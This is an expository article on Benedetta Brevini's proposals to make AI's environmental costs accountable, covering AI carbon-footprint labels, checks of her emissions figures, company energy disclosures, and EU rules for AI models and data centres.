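# Benedetta Brevini's proposals for environmental accountability and regulation of AI

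## Who Benedetta Brevini is and why she wants AI's environmental costs regulated

Benedetta Brevini is a scholar of the political economy of communication, a field that studies who owns and controls communication systems and who gains or loses as a result. She is an associate professor at the University of Sydney and a visiting professor at New York University, and previously worked as a journalist for CNBC, RAI and The Guardian. Since 2020 she has argued that public debate about artificial intelligence (AI) leaves out the technology's environmental harm, and that the companies behind it should answer for that harm. She proposes a public label for the carbon footprint of AI products, public ownership of AI infrastructure, and binding rules for models, devices and data centres, which house servers used to store data and to train and run AI models.

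### Her writings, talks and interviews

Brevini studied broadcasters, large media companies and climate communication before turning to AI. She published *Public Service Broadcasting Online* in 2013 and, with Graham Murdock, *Carbon Capitalism and Communication* in 2017, about the energy, materials and waste behind digital media. She first made her argument about AI in *Black boxes, not green*, a 2020 article in *Big Data & Society*, and expanded it into a book, *Is AI Good for the Planet?* (2021).

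Most of her later writing on the subject restates the book and adds to it. She published a handbook chapter, *Myths, techno solutionism and artificial intelligence*, in 2023. A 2024 chapter in Ponce Del Castillo's *Artificial intelligence, labour and society*, published by the European Trade Union Institute (ETUI), contains several of her policy proposals. She wrote one chapter alone and a debate summary with six colleagues for d'Haenens, De Nolf and Zaman's essay collection *AI* (2025), which grew out of two symposia of the Belgian university KU Leuven. Her latest piece, *Between Power and Nature*, appeared in the journal The Political Economy of Communication on 18 January 2026.

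She has also made her case in talks and interviews. She was the guest speaker at the ETUI's webinar *Artificial intelligence, artificial solutions* on 5 July 2022. On 21 November 2024, during the UN climate summit in Baku, she joined the Institute for Public Knowledge's panel *Exploring the Environmental Costs of AI* in New York. She also gave a recorded talk in the conference session *Green Digital Literacy* on 13 June, apparently in 2025. She goes further in two interviews than in the talks. The Syllabus' *Benedetta Brevini on the AI sublime bubble* is undated, but its references to GPT-4 and to a recent report by the UN's climate panel point to 2023. Context's *Q&A* dates from around the start of October 2025, since it says that the US energy secretary's Reuters interview of 25 September 2025 took place "last week".

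### AI as machines, and why the other picture persists

In her ETUI chapter, Brevini defines AI as "technologies, machines or infrastructures" that use huge amounts of energy to compute, analyse or categorise. She starts from what AI is made of, whereas definitions usually start from what it does, such as recognising, predicting or conversing. This matters to her politics because a machine has an owner, a location and an electricity bill, all of which a regulator can ask about.

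She thinks the more familiar picture of AI as a weightless solver of problems keeps those questions off the agenda. She borrows from the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, who called the early period of a new technology its "sublime" phase, when people expect it to fix whatever the last one failed to fix. Her favourite example is a 2018 World Economic Forum report that offers AI as an answer to climate change, biodiversity loss, water management and air pollution. Once people accept such promises as common sense, she told The Syllabus, hardly anyone challenges them. Language also reinforces the picture, because people hear "the cloud" and think of something white and fluffy, so she tries to picture data centres as dusty and very noisy.

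Brevini also argues that policymakers talk a great deal about AI ethics and very little about energy or mining because large technology companies, their public relations firms and the academics they fund set the terms of the discussion. She calls the few companies that own most AI infrastructure the "Digital Lords", and names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google among them. Governments benefit too, because the promise that AI will repair the climate spares them the harder job of changing how the economy uses resources.

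Brevini acknowledges that the debate about AI's environmental costs has changed since 2020. In 2022 the European Commission recognised that digital technologies burden the environment, which she called a great victory. By late 2024 she was describing a dramatic shift in public attention, which she attributed to the electricity and water that generative AI consumes. In *Between Power and Nature*, she now objects that reporting is limited to data centres, although much of the damage happens before the servers arrive and after they leave.

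### From the mine to the dump

Brevini calls her alternative the "eco-political economy of AI". It combines the usual questions of her field (who owns AI infrastructure, how companies and states deal with each other, and who does the work) with an account of the environmental harm across the whole supply chain, which she divides into three stages. The total harm, from mining through manufacture and use to disposal, is the life-cycle footprint.

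AI's environmental costs begin with mining, since the hardware needs copper, cobalt, nickel, lithium and rare earth elements, much of which comes from poorer countries. In the Leuven collection, Brevini describes small-scale cobalt miners who work without safety equipment and breathe dust that can cause a fatal lung disease. She also describes lithium operations in Chile's Atacama Desert that divert fresh water from local communities. She regards this as a continuation of colonial extraction, in which mining sends the minerals abroad and leaves poisoned water behind.

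Companies then train models and the public uses them, which is the stage most people have heard about. Training is the computation that produces a model from data. Inference is the computation that runs each time someone uses the finished model, and Brevini notes that it too is becoming more energy-intensive. Both happen in data centres, which also need water for cooling. She often cites the rise in water use between 2021 and 2022, 20% at Google's data centres and 34% at Microsoft, and links it to the launch of generative AI services. But ChatGPT opened to the public only on 30 November 2022, so the public's use of chatbots explains hardly any of the increases, though model training and the general growth of cloud services may have contributed.

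Finally, discarded electronic equipment becomes e-waste, and rich countries ship much of it to places such as Kenya. The world produced 62 million tonnes of e-waste in 2022, 82% more than in 2010, and the quantity is growing five times as fast as documented recycling. Those UN figures cover refrigerators and telephones as well as servers, and Brevini does not estimate AI's share. But she argues that new generations of AI chips lead data centres to replace working equipment sooner.

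Eike Petersen, a machine learning researcher who is otherwise sceptical of Brevini's book, supports her insistence on considering the whole chain. In *Book review* (2022), published in the journal Prometheus, he cites research that attributes by far the larger share of information technology's carbon impact to making hardware and building infrastructure. Emissions from making and disposing of equipment are called embodied emissions, and an account that covers only electricity use misses them.

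### Checking the figures

Three numbers recur in Brevini's work, and none of them measures quite what she uses it for.

The best-known figure Brevini cites is 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, which she gives as the emissions from training "a common AI linguistics" model, equal to five times the lifetime emissions of an average American car. The figure comes from *Energy and Policy Considerations for Deep Learning in NLP* (Strubell, Ganesh and McCallum, 2019), where it refers to a neural architecture search, an automated procedure that tries many model designs to find a good one. Such searches are much rarer than ordinary training runs, since a developer can run one once and reuse the design. For an ordinary training run of BERT, a widely used language model at the time, the same paper gives about two thirds of a tonne.

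Even for the search, the estimate was far too high. Patterson and colleagues (2021), in *Carbon Emissions and Large Neural Network Training*, recalculated it at 3.2 tonnes, 88 times less. Google had used more efficient chips and a more efficient data centre than Strubell and colleagues assumed, which accounts for a factor of about five. It had also searched with a much smaller version of the model, which accounts for a factor of nearly nineteen. Most of Patterson's team worked at Google and knew these details. Strubell's team had to guess them, which supports Brevini's case for disclosure even though the error undermines her number.

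Even after the correction, training a large model can take a lot of energy. Patterson and colleagues also estimated that training GPT-3, OpenAI's large language model of 2020, took 1,287 megawatt-hours of electricity and emitted about 550 tonnes. That is nearly twice the old figure of 284 tonnes, and it describes an actual training run. The debate summary that Brevini co-wrote in 2025 uses the GPT-3 estimate, but her article of January 2026 goes back to the old figure, which her argument doesn't need.

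Her lithium figures have different faults: they are inconsistent, and they show almost nothing about AI's share of demand. In the ETUI chapter and again in 2026, she reports that EU demand will rise by 3,500% by 2050, to 36 times its present level. In the Leuven chapter, demand reaches 18 times the current level by 2030 and 60 times by 2050. She gave The Syllabus a figure of 3,000% within ten years. All of these figures go back to the European Commission, whose projections chiefly reflect demand from electric cars and energy storage. Brevini herself writes that the lithium is "mainly for use in batteries". The projections are still good evidence of pressure on places like the Atacama.

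The third number is a forecast that information and communications technology could account for more than 14% of worldwide greenhouse gas emissions by 2040, up from 1–1.6% in 2007. It likely comes from a 2018 article by Lotfi Belkhir and Ahmed Elmeligi, which Brevini's ETUI chapter lists among its references. They measured the 14% against the world's total emissions in 2016, which Brevini doesn't mention. The forecast also covers the entire sector, including telephones and networks, and predates the boom in generative AI. It could turn out too high or too low for reasons unrelated to AI.

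Better evidence now comes from the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body that tracks energy supply and demand. Its *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* reports that data centres used 485 terawatt-hours (485 billion kilowatt-hours) of electricity in 2025 and projects that they will use about 950 in 2030, around 3% of global demand. Consumption by data centres that specialise in AI should triple over the same period. The IEA's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* puts that year's growth at 17% for all data centres, against 3% for electricity demand as a whole. Enlit, an energy industry outlet, gives the IEA's figure for AI-focused data centres as 50%.

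These numbers support Brevini's view that electricity use is growing, but suggest the problem is smaller than she implies. Three per cent of the world's electricity is a lot for one kind of building but a small share of the total, and it covers all data centres, including those that don't run AI. The IEA also finds that the electricity needed per AI task is falling at a rate unprecedented in the history of energy. Total consumption is still rising because more people use AI and they use it for more demanding tasks. Brevini made a similar point in 2024, when she wrote that efficiency gains in data centres were too slow to offset the growing demand for computation.

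How much carbon is emitted to generate all this electricity depends on the power stations that supply it. The outlook is not encouraging, at least in the United States. Reuters' *US urges utilities to keep coal-fired plants running as AI demand booms* (2025) quotes the energy secretary, Chris Wright, on the administration's wish to delay closing coal plants, partly to supply AI.

### Does AI make people consume more?

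Brevini's most ambitious claim is that AI harms the environment indirectly, by increasing consumption, as well as directly through data centres. Companies use AI to collect and analyse data about people, then to personalise products and make advertising more effective. People buy more as a result, and everything they buy takes energy and materials to make. She calls the outcome "uberconsumerism" and says AI services bear major responsibility for it. If she is right, the indirect damage could be larger than the direct damage.

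Petersen finds the claim that AI increases consumption plausible but unproven. He writes that Brevini offers little scientific evidence for it and that he could find little elsewhere. Consumer demand was rising long before AI spread. He also points to a McKinsey report that attributes a sizable part of the expected gains from AI to firms that adopt it taking customers from firms that don't, which adds nothing to total consumption. Until someone compares what people buy with and without AI-driven marketing, the claim is best treated as a hypothesis. It is a weak basis for regulation, but most of Brevini's proposals don't depend on it.

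Petersen also objects that the book gives comparatively little space to AI's environmental benefits. He lists better batteries and materials, more efficient supply chains, monitoring of deforestation and emissions, maintenance that lets wind turbines last longer, and farming that uses less water and pesticide. Brevini does discuss drones that map forest biomass and a watershed in northern China where machine learning forecasts rainfall and streamflow. She argues that such tools help manage the effects of climate change but are not green themselves, and that the same industry sells AI to oil and gas companies so that they can extract more. Petersen replies to the point about oil and gas that the fault lies with continued fossil extraction, not with AI.

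Neither of them adds up both the costs and the benefits. More recent evidence tends to support Brevini for now. Eco-Business' *AI's energy appetite is outpacing deployment of AI-based climate solutions* uses IEA analysis to describe AI infrastructure growing faster than the reforms in physical, social and economic systems needed to support it. But a full account would also have to include benefits that arrive late.

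Petersen's remaining complaint is that Brevini sometimes attributes the whole information technology industry's footprint to AI. Brevini has heard this from engineers too. She told Context that she persists because AI is part of that industry and its supply chain, and because the AI boom drives the surge in chip production and the resulting waste. That is a fair reply for Nvidia's data centre chips. It is a much weaker one for the lithium in a car battery or the refrigerator on a dump in Nairobi, and any rule that charged AI companies for those would be hard to defend.

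Petersen, however, concludes that the book's final calls for transparency, technological literacy, activism and independent research are "almost tame", since Brevini traces the damage to an economy built on endless growth. Her comments to The Syllabus can serve as a reply. She said that getting rid of the capitalist framework within seven years seemed daunting, so she tries to be pragmatic. She wants to stop extracting fossil fuels first, and to put the climate emergency at the centre of every decision about technology.

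## A carbon footprint label for AI: what it would show and how it could be calculated

Brevini proposed a "Tech Carbon Footprint Label" in her 2024 chapter in Ponce Del Castillo's volume. It would describe the whole supply chain of the AI devices people use, including the raw materials, carbon costs and recycling options. In d'Haenens and colleagues' 2025 collection, she renamed it the "AI Carbon Footprint Label" and added the energy used for training, "overheads" (which she doesn't define) and disposal costs. The debate summary she co-wrote for the same book suggests a narrower label that would show the emissions of AI tools, modelled on food and energy-efficiency labels.

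These proposals would label different things. A phone's label can go on its box, and its maker can at least try to trace the materials. Training energy is used to produce a model, which may then run behind thousands of products. The debate summary refers to "everyday queries", so its label would presumably appear next to the chat window. Brevini doesn't choose between them. Her 2025 version puts training energy and recycling options on a single label for "a particular AI-powered device". If a phone's assistant runs in a distant data centre, that label would need figures from both the phone's maker and the model's developer.

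She also doesn't say who would calculate the figures, who would check them or whether companies would have to take part. In 2024 she wrote only that the label "could be implemented", and in 2025 she presented it as a companion to rules that make companies disclose their emissions. Neither of her lists includes water, although she often writes about it. She told Context that one must follow everything: carbon, rare metals, water use and where the devices end up. A label that covered all of these would need several numbers and a broader name than "carbon footprint".

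### Who would read it

In both chapters, the label is meant to help the public make more conscious choices and policymakers make better-informed decisions. The debate summary adds that a label would make the developer "(even a little) more accountable". Someone comparing two phones needs a grade or a single number, while an official drafting an efficiency rule needs the underlying data, which is too detailed to print on a box.

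A number is also useless to people who can't tell whether it is large or small. Brevini proposes green tech literacy, her term for teaching users and developers about the environmental harm computing causes. In 2024 she called for educational programmes on responsible energy consumption and the harms of "hyperconsumerism". The debate summary includes proposals to teach children about the footprint of their online activities and to make "green AI" training compulsory in engineering degrees.

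Her most convincing example is about researchers who run heavy computations. She told Context that they often say they get infinite resources but needed only a third of them. This is an anecdote, but it suggests that a label could work quickly among such researchers. If they see a job's footprint before submitting it, they can shrink the job without buying a different product.

### A worked example

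Brevini gives no method for calculating the label. The following formula is an illustration of how one could work, and isn't hers. It gives the footprint of a single task, such as one answer from a chatbot:

footprint per task = a × (E × g + M/L) / Q

E is the electricity a piece of equipment uses in a year, and g is the greenhouse gas emitted per kilowatt-hour on the local grid. M is the embodied emissions, spread evenly over L, the equipment's lifetime in years. The letter a is AI's share of the equipment, from 0 to 1, and Q is the number of AI tasks the equipment performs in a year.

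A hypothetical server draws five kilowatts continuously, or 43,800 kilowatt-hours a year. Making and disposing of it emits 3,000 kg of carbon dioxide equivalent. The table shows its yearly emissions on a grid that emits 0.3 kg per kilowatt-hour and on one that emits a tenth as much. The last row shows the effect of replacing the server on the cleaner grid after two years instead of four.

| Grid (kg per kWh) | Lifetime | Electricity (kg a year) | Hardware (kg a year) | Total (kg a year) | Electricity's share |
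|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4 years | 13,140 | 750 | 13,890 | 95% |
| 0.03 | 4 years | 1,314 | 750 | 2,064 | 64% |
| 0.03 | 2 years | 1,314 | 1,500 | 2,814 | 47% |

If the server runs only AI tasks and handles ten million a year, each task emits about 1.4 grams on the dirtier grid and 0.2 grams on the cleaner one. An energy-only label would omit 5% of the footprint on the dirtier grid and 36% on the cleaner one, so the omitted share grows as grids get cleaner. With early replacement, it would be more than half on the cleaner grid. These figures support Brevini's insistence on counting the whole supply chain and her worry about how quickly data centres discard equipment. But the cleaner grid still cuts the total by 85%, and a good label should reward a company for using it.

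The formula leaves out training emissions, which the 2025 label is supposed to show. One could divide a model's training emissions by the number of tasks it performs before its developer retires it, but nobody knows that number when the model comes out. GPT-3's estimated 550 tonnes would add 0.55 grams to each task if the model performed a billion of them, and about 0.006 grams if it performed a hundred billion. Printing the training total separately would be simpler.

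M is also hard to determine. Luccioni, Strubell and Crawford (2025), in *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects*, report that TSMC, which manufactures Nvidia's chips, doesn't publish detailed data about its suppliers or internal processes. They conclude that nobody can carry out a full life-cycle analysis of the graphics processing units (GPUs) that do most AI computation. A label that covers mining and manufacture would therefore rely partly on estimates, at least until chipmakers publish this data.

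### How much of a machine belongs to AI?

The server in the example ran only AI, so a was 1. Much computing equipment also does other work, and someone has to decide how much of its footprint to attribute to AI. This problem underlies the complaint in Petersen's *Book review* that the whole industry's footprint is attributed to AI, though he accepts that AI is at least partly responsible for a significant share of it.

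Suppose the server on the dirtier grid also stores email and processes payments. AI takes up 25% of its running time but uses 40% of its electricity, because AI tasks make the chips work harder. Dividing the server's emissions by running time assigns AI 3,473 kg a year, and dividing them by electricity use assigns it 5,556 kg. Both methods are defensible, but the second puts a figure on the label that is 60% higher. Assigning all the emissions to AI would give 13,890 kg.

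Brevini's reply, that AI is part of the industry's supply chain, doesn't settle which of these figures a label should show. The choice hardly matters for a data centre full of AI chips, where a is close to 1 under any method. For phones and other devices, the name she chose in 2024 suggests a solution. A *Tech* Carbon Footprint Label could state the footprint of the whole device and make no claim about AI's part in it, so a would drop out of the calculation. Buyers wouldn't learn whether the AI features made any difference, but they would get a number that the manufacturer could defend. For chatbots and other online services, whoever runs the label would still have to choose one method of dividing the footprint and require every company to use it, because labels based on different methods can't be compared.

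### What companies and researchers already publish

A few companies publish some of these numbers voluntarily. In *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale*, Elsworth, Huang and colleagues (2025) used power readings from Google's servers. They found that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant in May 2025 used 0.24 watt-hours of electricity, emitted 0.03 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent and consumed 0.26 millilitres of water. They note that a television uses more energy than this in nine seconds. Their formula for emissions closely resembles the one above, and hardware accounts for about 30% of the emissions they calculated.

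The emissions figure depends heavily on the accounting method. Google uses "market-based" accounting, which credits a company for the clean electricity it buys and gives an emission rate of 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. "Location-based" accounting uses the actual mix of power stations on the local grids and gives 345 grams. At that rate, the same prompt would emit about 0.09 grams, nearly three times as much. *Misinformation by Omission* (Luccioni, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2025) argues that market-based accounting lets companies significantly under-report their emissions, and calls for location-based accounting to be mandatory.

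Google included more energy use in its estimate than it had to. When Elsworth and colleagues counted only the AI chips in the most efficient data centres, as many earlier studies in effect did, the result fell from 0.24 to 0.10 watt-hours. Two months earlier, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT prompt. As Elsworth and colleagues point out, he didn't explain what that number included, so nobody can compare it with theirs.

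The French developer Mistral has come closer to what Brevini wants. Mistral AI's *Our contribution to a global environmental standard for AI* (2025) summarises a life-cycle study conducted with the consultancy Carbone 4 and ADEME, the French ecological transition agency. A 400-token answer from its assistant, roughly 300 words, produces 1.14 grams of emissions and consumes 45 millilitres of water. It also uses up minerals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, the standard unit for resource depletion. For the underlying model, Mistral Large 2, the company reports 20,400 tonnes of emissions and 281,000 cubic metres of water. It presents these totals as the footprint of training but also as the position "after 18 months of usage", so it is unclear how much comes from training. Mistral calls the study a first approximation, and had to estimate the embodied emissions of its GPUs.

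The companies' figures show Gemini emitting 38 times less per answer than Mistral's assistant and using about 170 times less water, but the companies calculated them differently. Mistral used location-based accounting and counted more of the supply chain, and the two companies measured different kinds of answer. Gemini may well be more efficient, because Google designs its own chips and runs them at enormous scale, but nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the gap is real. A label would need a common standard before it could rank even these two products fairly.

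AI Energy Score, a project led by the researchers Sasha Luccioni and Boris Gamazaychikov, makes models comparable by testing them itself. It runs them on the same type of Nvidia chip, on 1,000 examples of each of ten tasks, and awards one to five stars, with more stars for lower energy use. Its leaderboard includes results from December 2025 that differ 23-fold within one class of models. The stars are easy to misread because text generators are rated only against others in their size class, so a five-star large model can use far more energy than a one-star small one. The project also recalculates the stars about every six months, and a model can lose some only because other models have improved.

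Developers of closed models such as GPT and Claude don't have to submit them for testing. On 29 September 2026 the Sustainable AI Group released CLEER, a method for estimating closed models' energy use from outside. It measures more than 20 open models under realistic conditions, matches each closed model to the open ones that perform most similarly, and infers its energy use from theirs. Carbon Trust's *The carbon impact of AI video generation* (2026) lists Luccioni and Gamazaychikov as members of the group, so they are behind much of the outside scrutiny of AI's energy use.

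According to CLEER, the choice of model can change the energy used for the same task more than 30-fold. A typical session with an AI agent, which works through many steps on its own, uses 27 times as much energy as a typical chat with the same model. A label based on the median chat prompt would therefore give little information about the heaviest uses.

The table compares what the four efforts count. The details for CLEER come from Sustainable AI Group's *CLEER Dashboard*.

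| Source | Unit | What it counts | What it omits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elsworth and colleagues | Median Gemini text prompt | Electricity for AI chips, other processors, memory, idle machines and cooling; cooling water; embodied emissions of the computing hardware | Training, outside networks, users' devices |
| Mistral AI | 400-token answer, plus a total for the model | Electricity, water, mineral depletion, server manufacture | Users' devices |
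| AI Energy Score | 1,000 queries on a set task | Electricity used by GPUs | Training, other components, cooling, carbon, water, manufacture |
| Sustainable AI Group | Chat or agent session | Electricity for servers, idle capacity and cooling; embodied emissions of hardware and buildings | Training, water (planned) |

None of them gives recycling options or disposal costs, which Brevini's 2025 label would include.

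### Most companies publish nothing

Luccioni and colleagues examined 754 notable AI models released between 2010 and early 2025. The share whose developers directly reported energy use or emissions peaked at 10% in 2022, then fell sharply as commercial models replaced research ones. They also looked at OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many companies' models. In May 2025, 84% of the text it processed, measured in tokens, went through models with no environmental disclosure, and 2% went through models whose developers had reported directly.

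*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) found much the same later in the year. Ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral, disclosed none of the key environmental information about building their models. This is consistent with Google's paper, which leaves out training. Mistral's inclusion is more surprising given its life-cycle study, but the index may have assessed a different model or applied a stricter test.

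Without reliable figures, people repeat weak ones. Of 100 news articles about ChatGPT's energy use that Luccioni and colleagues checked, 53 repeated that a query takes about 3 watt-hours or ten times as much energy as a Google search. They traced this to an offhand remark about cost by the chairman of Google's parent company, combined with a 2009 figure for searches. The debate summary that Brevini co-wrote contains a similar comparison, at about five times a web search. Brevini's use of the 284-tonne training figure is another example, and a reliable label would have prevented that mistake.

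Pressure for disclosure grew in 2026, but it still relies on voluntary action. On 23 June, the UN secretary-general, António Guterres, announced an initiative asking the major developers to measure and report the impact of their data centres, according to PYMNTS's *UN Pushes for Greater Transparency on AI’s Environmental Footprint* (2026). Such reports wouldn't by themselves provide a figure for each product. *How can AI accelerate the green transition?* (2026) considers highly ambitious international regulation unrealistic at present and recommends labels or indicators as a way to bring willing companies together. However, the companies with the worst figures have the least reason to join, which is an argument for the reporting duties that Brevini also supports.

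### Would a label change what people buy?

Brevini expects the label to raise awareness, and that awareness to change choices. She cites no evidence for either step in her two chapters, and the debate summary bases the idea on food and energy labels without discussing how well those work. Luccioni and colleagues also mention food labelling, but only to show that companies in a competitive industry can disclose what is in their products. Their example doesn't show whether shoppers act on the information. The AI Energy Score project and Mistral both hope that buyers will use ratings to pick more efficient models, but neither offers purchasing data showing that they do.

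The OpenRouter figures are mildly discouraging because its customers can switch models easily, yet they sent most of their work to companies that disclose nothing. This evidence isn't conclusive, since these customers had no label to consult and may have needed abilities that the more transparent models lacked.

CLEER's results suggest that a label could help customers who choose by price find a lower-energy model in about one in five comparisons, where the cheaper of two models had the higher estimated energy use. In the rest, the cheaper model's estimated energy use was the same or lower. A label would tell users of free chatbots more, since they have no prices to compare, but many of them don't choose which model answers.

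Large organisations seem a more promising audience for a label than individual shoppers. AI Energy Score offers template contract clauses under which a supplier may be in breach if it doesn't disclose its energy data, and Mistral suggests that public institutions consider model size and efficiency when they buy. A purchasing department can apply such a rule to thousands of employees at once, regardless of their views on the climate.

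Even a label that steered everyone to efficient models might not reduce emissions. *From Efficiency Gains to Rebound Effects* applies Jevons' paradox to AI. Jevons, a nineteenth-century economist, noticed that using coal more efficiently led Britain to burn more of it. By Google's own figures, its energy use per median prompt fell 33-fold in the year to May 2025, without any public label, while the company's total electricity consumption had been growing. A label that gave only the footprint per task would have shown only the improvement. Printing the service's yearly total next to it would let readers see whether the total had fallen too.

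## Binding rules for AI models, data centres and devices

Brevini wants rules that companies must obey, and she thinks Europe's main AI law has too few of them. In her chapter for d'Haenens and colleagues, she writes that the EU AI Act of 2024 "fails to meaningfully incorporate binding environmental regulations". The Act lets companies adopt voluntary codes of conduct, which may include sustainability commitments, but she calls this inadequate. The Act indeed sets no limit on the energy an AI model may use. However, she doesn't mention that it requires developers of general-purpose AI models, its term for models that can do many different tasks, to record energy consumption.

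### What the AI Act requires

In the same collection, the legal scholar Peggy Valcke finds five places where the Act explicitly mentions environmental protection or sustainability. None of them obliges a company to use less energy. Environmental protection is one of the values the Act is meant to uphold. It is also a subject for technical standards, voluntary codes and the European Commission's evaluations of the Act, the first of which is due by August 2028. The Act also lets developers who test new systems under a regulator's supervision reuse personal data for sustainability purposes.

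The European Parliament had asked for more in June 2023, when it voted to make environmental friendliness a general principle for all AI systems, with sustainability targets to follow eventually. Developers of general-purpose models would have had to reduce their energy use and build in ways to measure and log what the models consume. The Commission would have had to issue guidelines on calculating and reporting carbon footprints. Parliament also wanted public funding for environmentally beneficial AI research, and evaluations of the Act that examined energy, resources and waste. The final text contains none of these amendments. The one on general-purpose models came closest to Brevini's aims, because it would have required developers to reduce energy use as well as record it.

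Valcke saw something similar at the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, where she led Belgium's delegation in talks on an AI treaty. A draft required states to take "necessary measures" to preserve the environment. The final 2024 treaty mentions the environment only in its preamble, because states couldn't commit to measures that were so vague. The same objection could be made to Brevini's proposals, since she gives most of them only a sentence or two.

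Annex XI of the Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the "known or estimated energy consumption of the model" (artificialintelligenceact.eu). A developer that doesn't know the figure may estimate it from the computing resources used. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (Ebert, Gamazaychikov and colleagues, 2026) points out that the public has no right to see this information, which is available only to authorities bound by confidentiality rules.

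It is less clear whether the record must cover inference. MLex's *AI model providers asked to contribute to EU study on energy consumption* (2026) says that the law requires figures for both training and operations. Ebert and colleagues think the record covers only training, and their reading fits the text better. The Act lists the energy figure with other information about how the developer built the model, right after the computing resources used "to train the model". A 2025 code of practice, which most major AI companies have signed, adds the computing used for inference. But the code is voluntary, and a signatory can leave it and demonstrate compliance with the Act another way.

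A record of training alone leaves out much of AI's computing and energy use. According to Ebert and colleagues, final training runs took up only 5.7% of OpenAI's computing budget in 2024, and research and development 64.5%. They also report that reasoning models, which work through a problem in steps before answering, used 30 times as much energy on average as models without that ability. Most of that difference arises during inference.

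The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act in July 2026, mainly to make it easier to apply. The guide *Digital Omnibus on AI* lists eleven changes, none of which concerns energy. The duties on general-purpose models still apply and are now easier to enforce, because the EU's AI Office can demand information from developers and fine them up to 5% of average daily turnover for each day a breach continues. However, the amendments postponed the main obligations for AI systems the Act classes as high-risk until December 2027 or August 2028. Those obligations include documenting the computing used for training, but not the energy.

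The Commission may fill some of the gaps itself. Digital Watch's *EU consultation closes on AI energy measurement* describes a study that the Commission ordered on how to measure AI's energy use during training and inference. The study will also inform the design of a possible AI energy and emissions label.

### Green certificates for data centres

In her chapter for Ponce Del Castillo, Brevini proposes "government-mandated green certifications for server farms and centres to achieve zero emissions". She doesn't say which data centres would need a certificate, who would inspect them or what would happen to one that failed. She doesn't define "zero" either. No data centre could pass if the target included embodied emissions, because making chips and concrete releases greenhouse gases. If the target covered only electricity, the certificate would leave out the mining and manufacturing that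 she insists on counting. A legislator would also have to decide whether an operator could reach zero by buying renewable electricity generated elsewhere.

The EU's Energy Efficiency Directive, revised in 2023, comes closest. It requires operators to report the energy and water use of any data centre whose computing equipment needs at least 500 kilowatts. The European Commission publishes the data only in aggregate, so outsiders can't look up a particular data centre. The debate summary that Brevini co-wrote in 2025 calls the directive "potentially powerful but underutilized".

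The Commission has since taken a step towards using it by adopting a scheme to rate individual data centres on 21 September 2026. Parliament and the Council of member states then had two months to examine the scheme. Under the July draft, as described in Linklaters' *Sustainability labelling for European data centres* (2026), each centre receives one grade from A to G for energy efficiency and another for water. The label also gives information on energy sources, readiness to reuse waste heat and how flexibly the centre can respond to the electricity grid's needs. The EU's database generates the labels from operators' reports, and the first are due by 15 August 2027.

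The scheme does less than Brevini asked for. A data centre rated G can keep operating, and no inspector has to verify the figures, although the Commission must consider partial auditing when it reviews the scheme by the end of 2028. The scheme also isn't evidence of her influence. According to DLA Piper's *EU Commission proposes new data centre sustainability rating label* (2026), the Commission's power to act comes from the 2023 directive, which predates her chapter.

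The energy grade depends on power usage effectiveness (PUE), a data centre's total energy consumption divided by the consumption of its computing equipment. A PUE of 1.2 means that cooling and other overheads add 20% to what the computers use. The European Commission's *Annexes to the Delegated Act* (2026) sets the maximum PUE at 1.15 for an A, 1.25 for a B and 1.35 for a C. The following table applies these limits to a hypothetical data centre.

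| | Computing (MW) | Overheads (MW) | Total (MW) | PUE | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At first | 10 | 2 | 12 | 1.20 | B |
| After installing more efficient servers | 7 | 2 | 9 | 1.29 | C |
| After a large expansion | 50 | 5 | 55 | 1.10 | A |

More efficient servers cut total consumption by 25%, but the grade falls because computers now account for a smaller share of the total. In practice, cooling needs would also fall somewhat, which would reduce the effect. The expansion more than quadruples consumption and earns an A. A centre powered entirely by coal could also earn an A, since PUE doesn't measure carbon.

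The expansion illustrates a problem that Onitiu, Wachter and Mittelstadt analyse in *The efficiency paradox in EU data centre policy* (2026). Operators can keep building while their average scores hold steady or improve, so good scores can hide a growing strain on power grids and water supplies. Rising demand can also cancel out efficiency savings, as in Jevons' paradox. The paper proposes a new regulation that would make operators report the trade-offs behind their PUE and water scores and would track results over time. The Uptime Institute's *Draft EED delegated regulation sidesteps critical issues* (2026) objects that the scheme doesn't address the efficiency of the computing equipment, which is the weakness in the table's second row. Publishing each centre's total consumption next to its grades would be a simple partial remedy for both problems.

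The July draft is also lenient on renewable energy. An operator can count certificates for electricity generated at any time of day in any interconnected market zone. A data centre could therefore run on gas at night and report solar power from a neighbouring country. A second indicator requires the timing to match and the power to come from new plants, but the label shows it separately. Mereu (2026), in *EU's new data center rating has a green certificate loophole*, also criticises the role of certificates. If Brevini's zero-emission certificate accepted the looser test, an operator could qualify without changing its building.

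The EU may follow its data-centre ratings with binding limits. Nordqvist (2026), in *EU publishes data-centre rating rules and opens consultation on minimum standards*, reports that the Commission is taking comments until 14 December 2026 and plans a legislative proposal for the second quarter of 2027. The Irish Times' *EU plans energy standards for data centres* (2026) reports that the standards would cover both existing and new centres. Japan has already attached a penalty to its efficiency target, which the EU has not yet done. Ebert and colleagues describe a national PUE target of 1.4 by 2030, with possible fines for operators that don't comply, although a PUE of 1.4 would earn only a D in Europe.

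### Longer lifetimes and spare parts

Brevini also wants policymakers to ask manufacturers to make smart devices last longer and to provide spare parts. A legislator would have to set how many years devices must last, decide whether the requirement covers software updates, and stop manufacturers from pricing parts so high that nobody buys them. Someone would also have to test durability and punish false claims about it.

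The EU has already done much of this for phones and tablets. Since June 2025, its product design rules have required manufacturers to supply important spare parts for seven years after they stop selling a model, and operating system updates for at least five. National authorities check products and impose penalties. A 2024 directive also requires manufacturers to repair certain goods for consumers. The European Commission extends the list of goods one product at a time, and its *Commission Delegated Directive (EU) 2026/74* (2026) added local space heaters.

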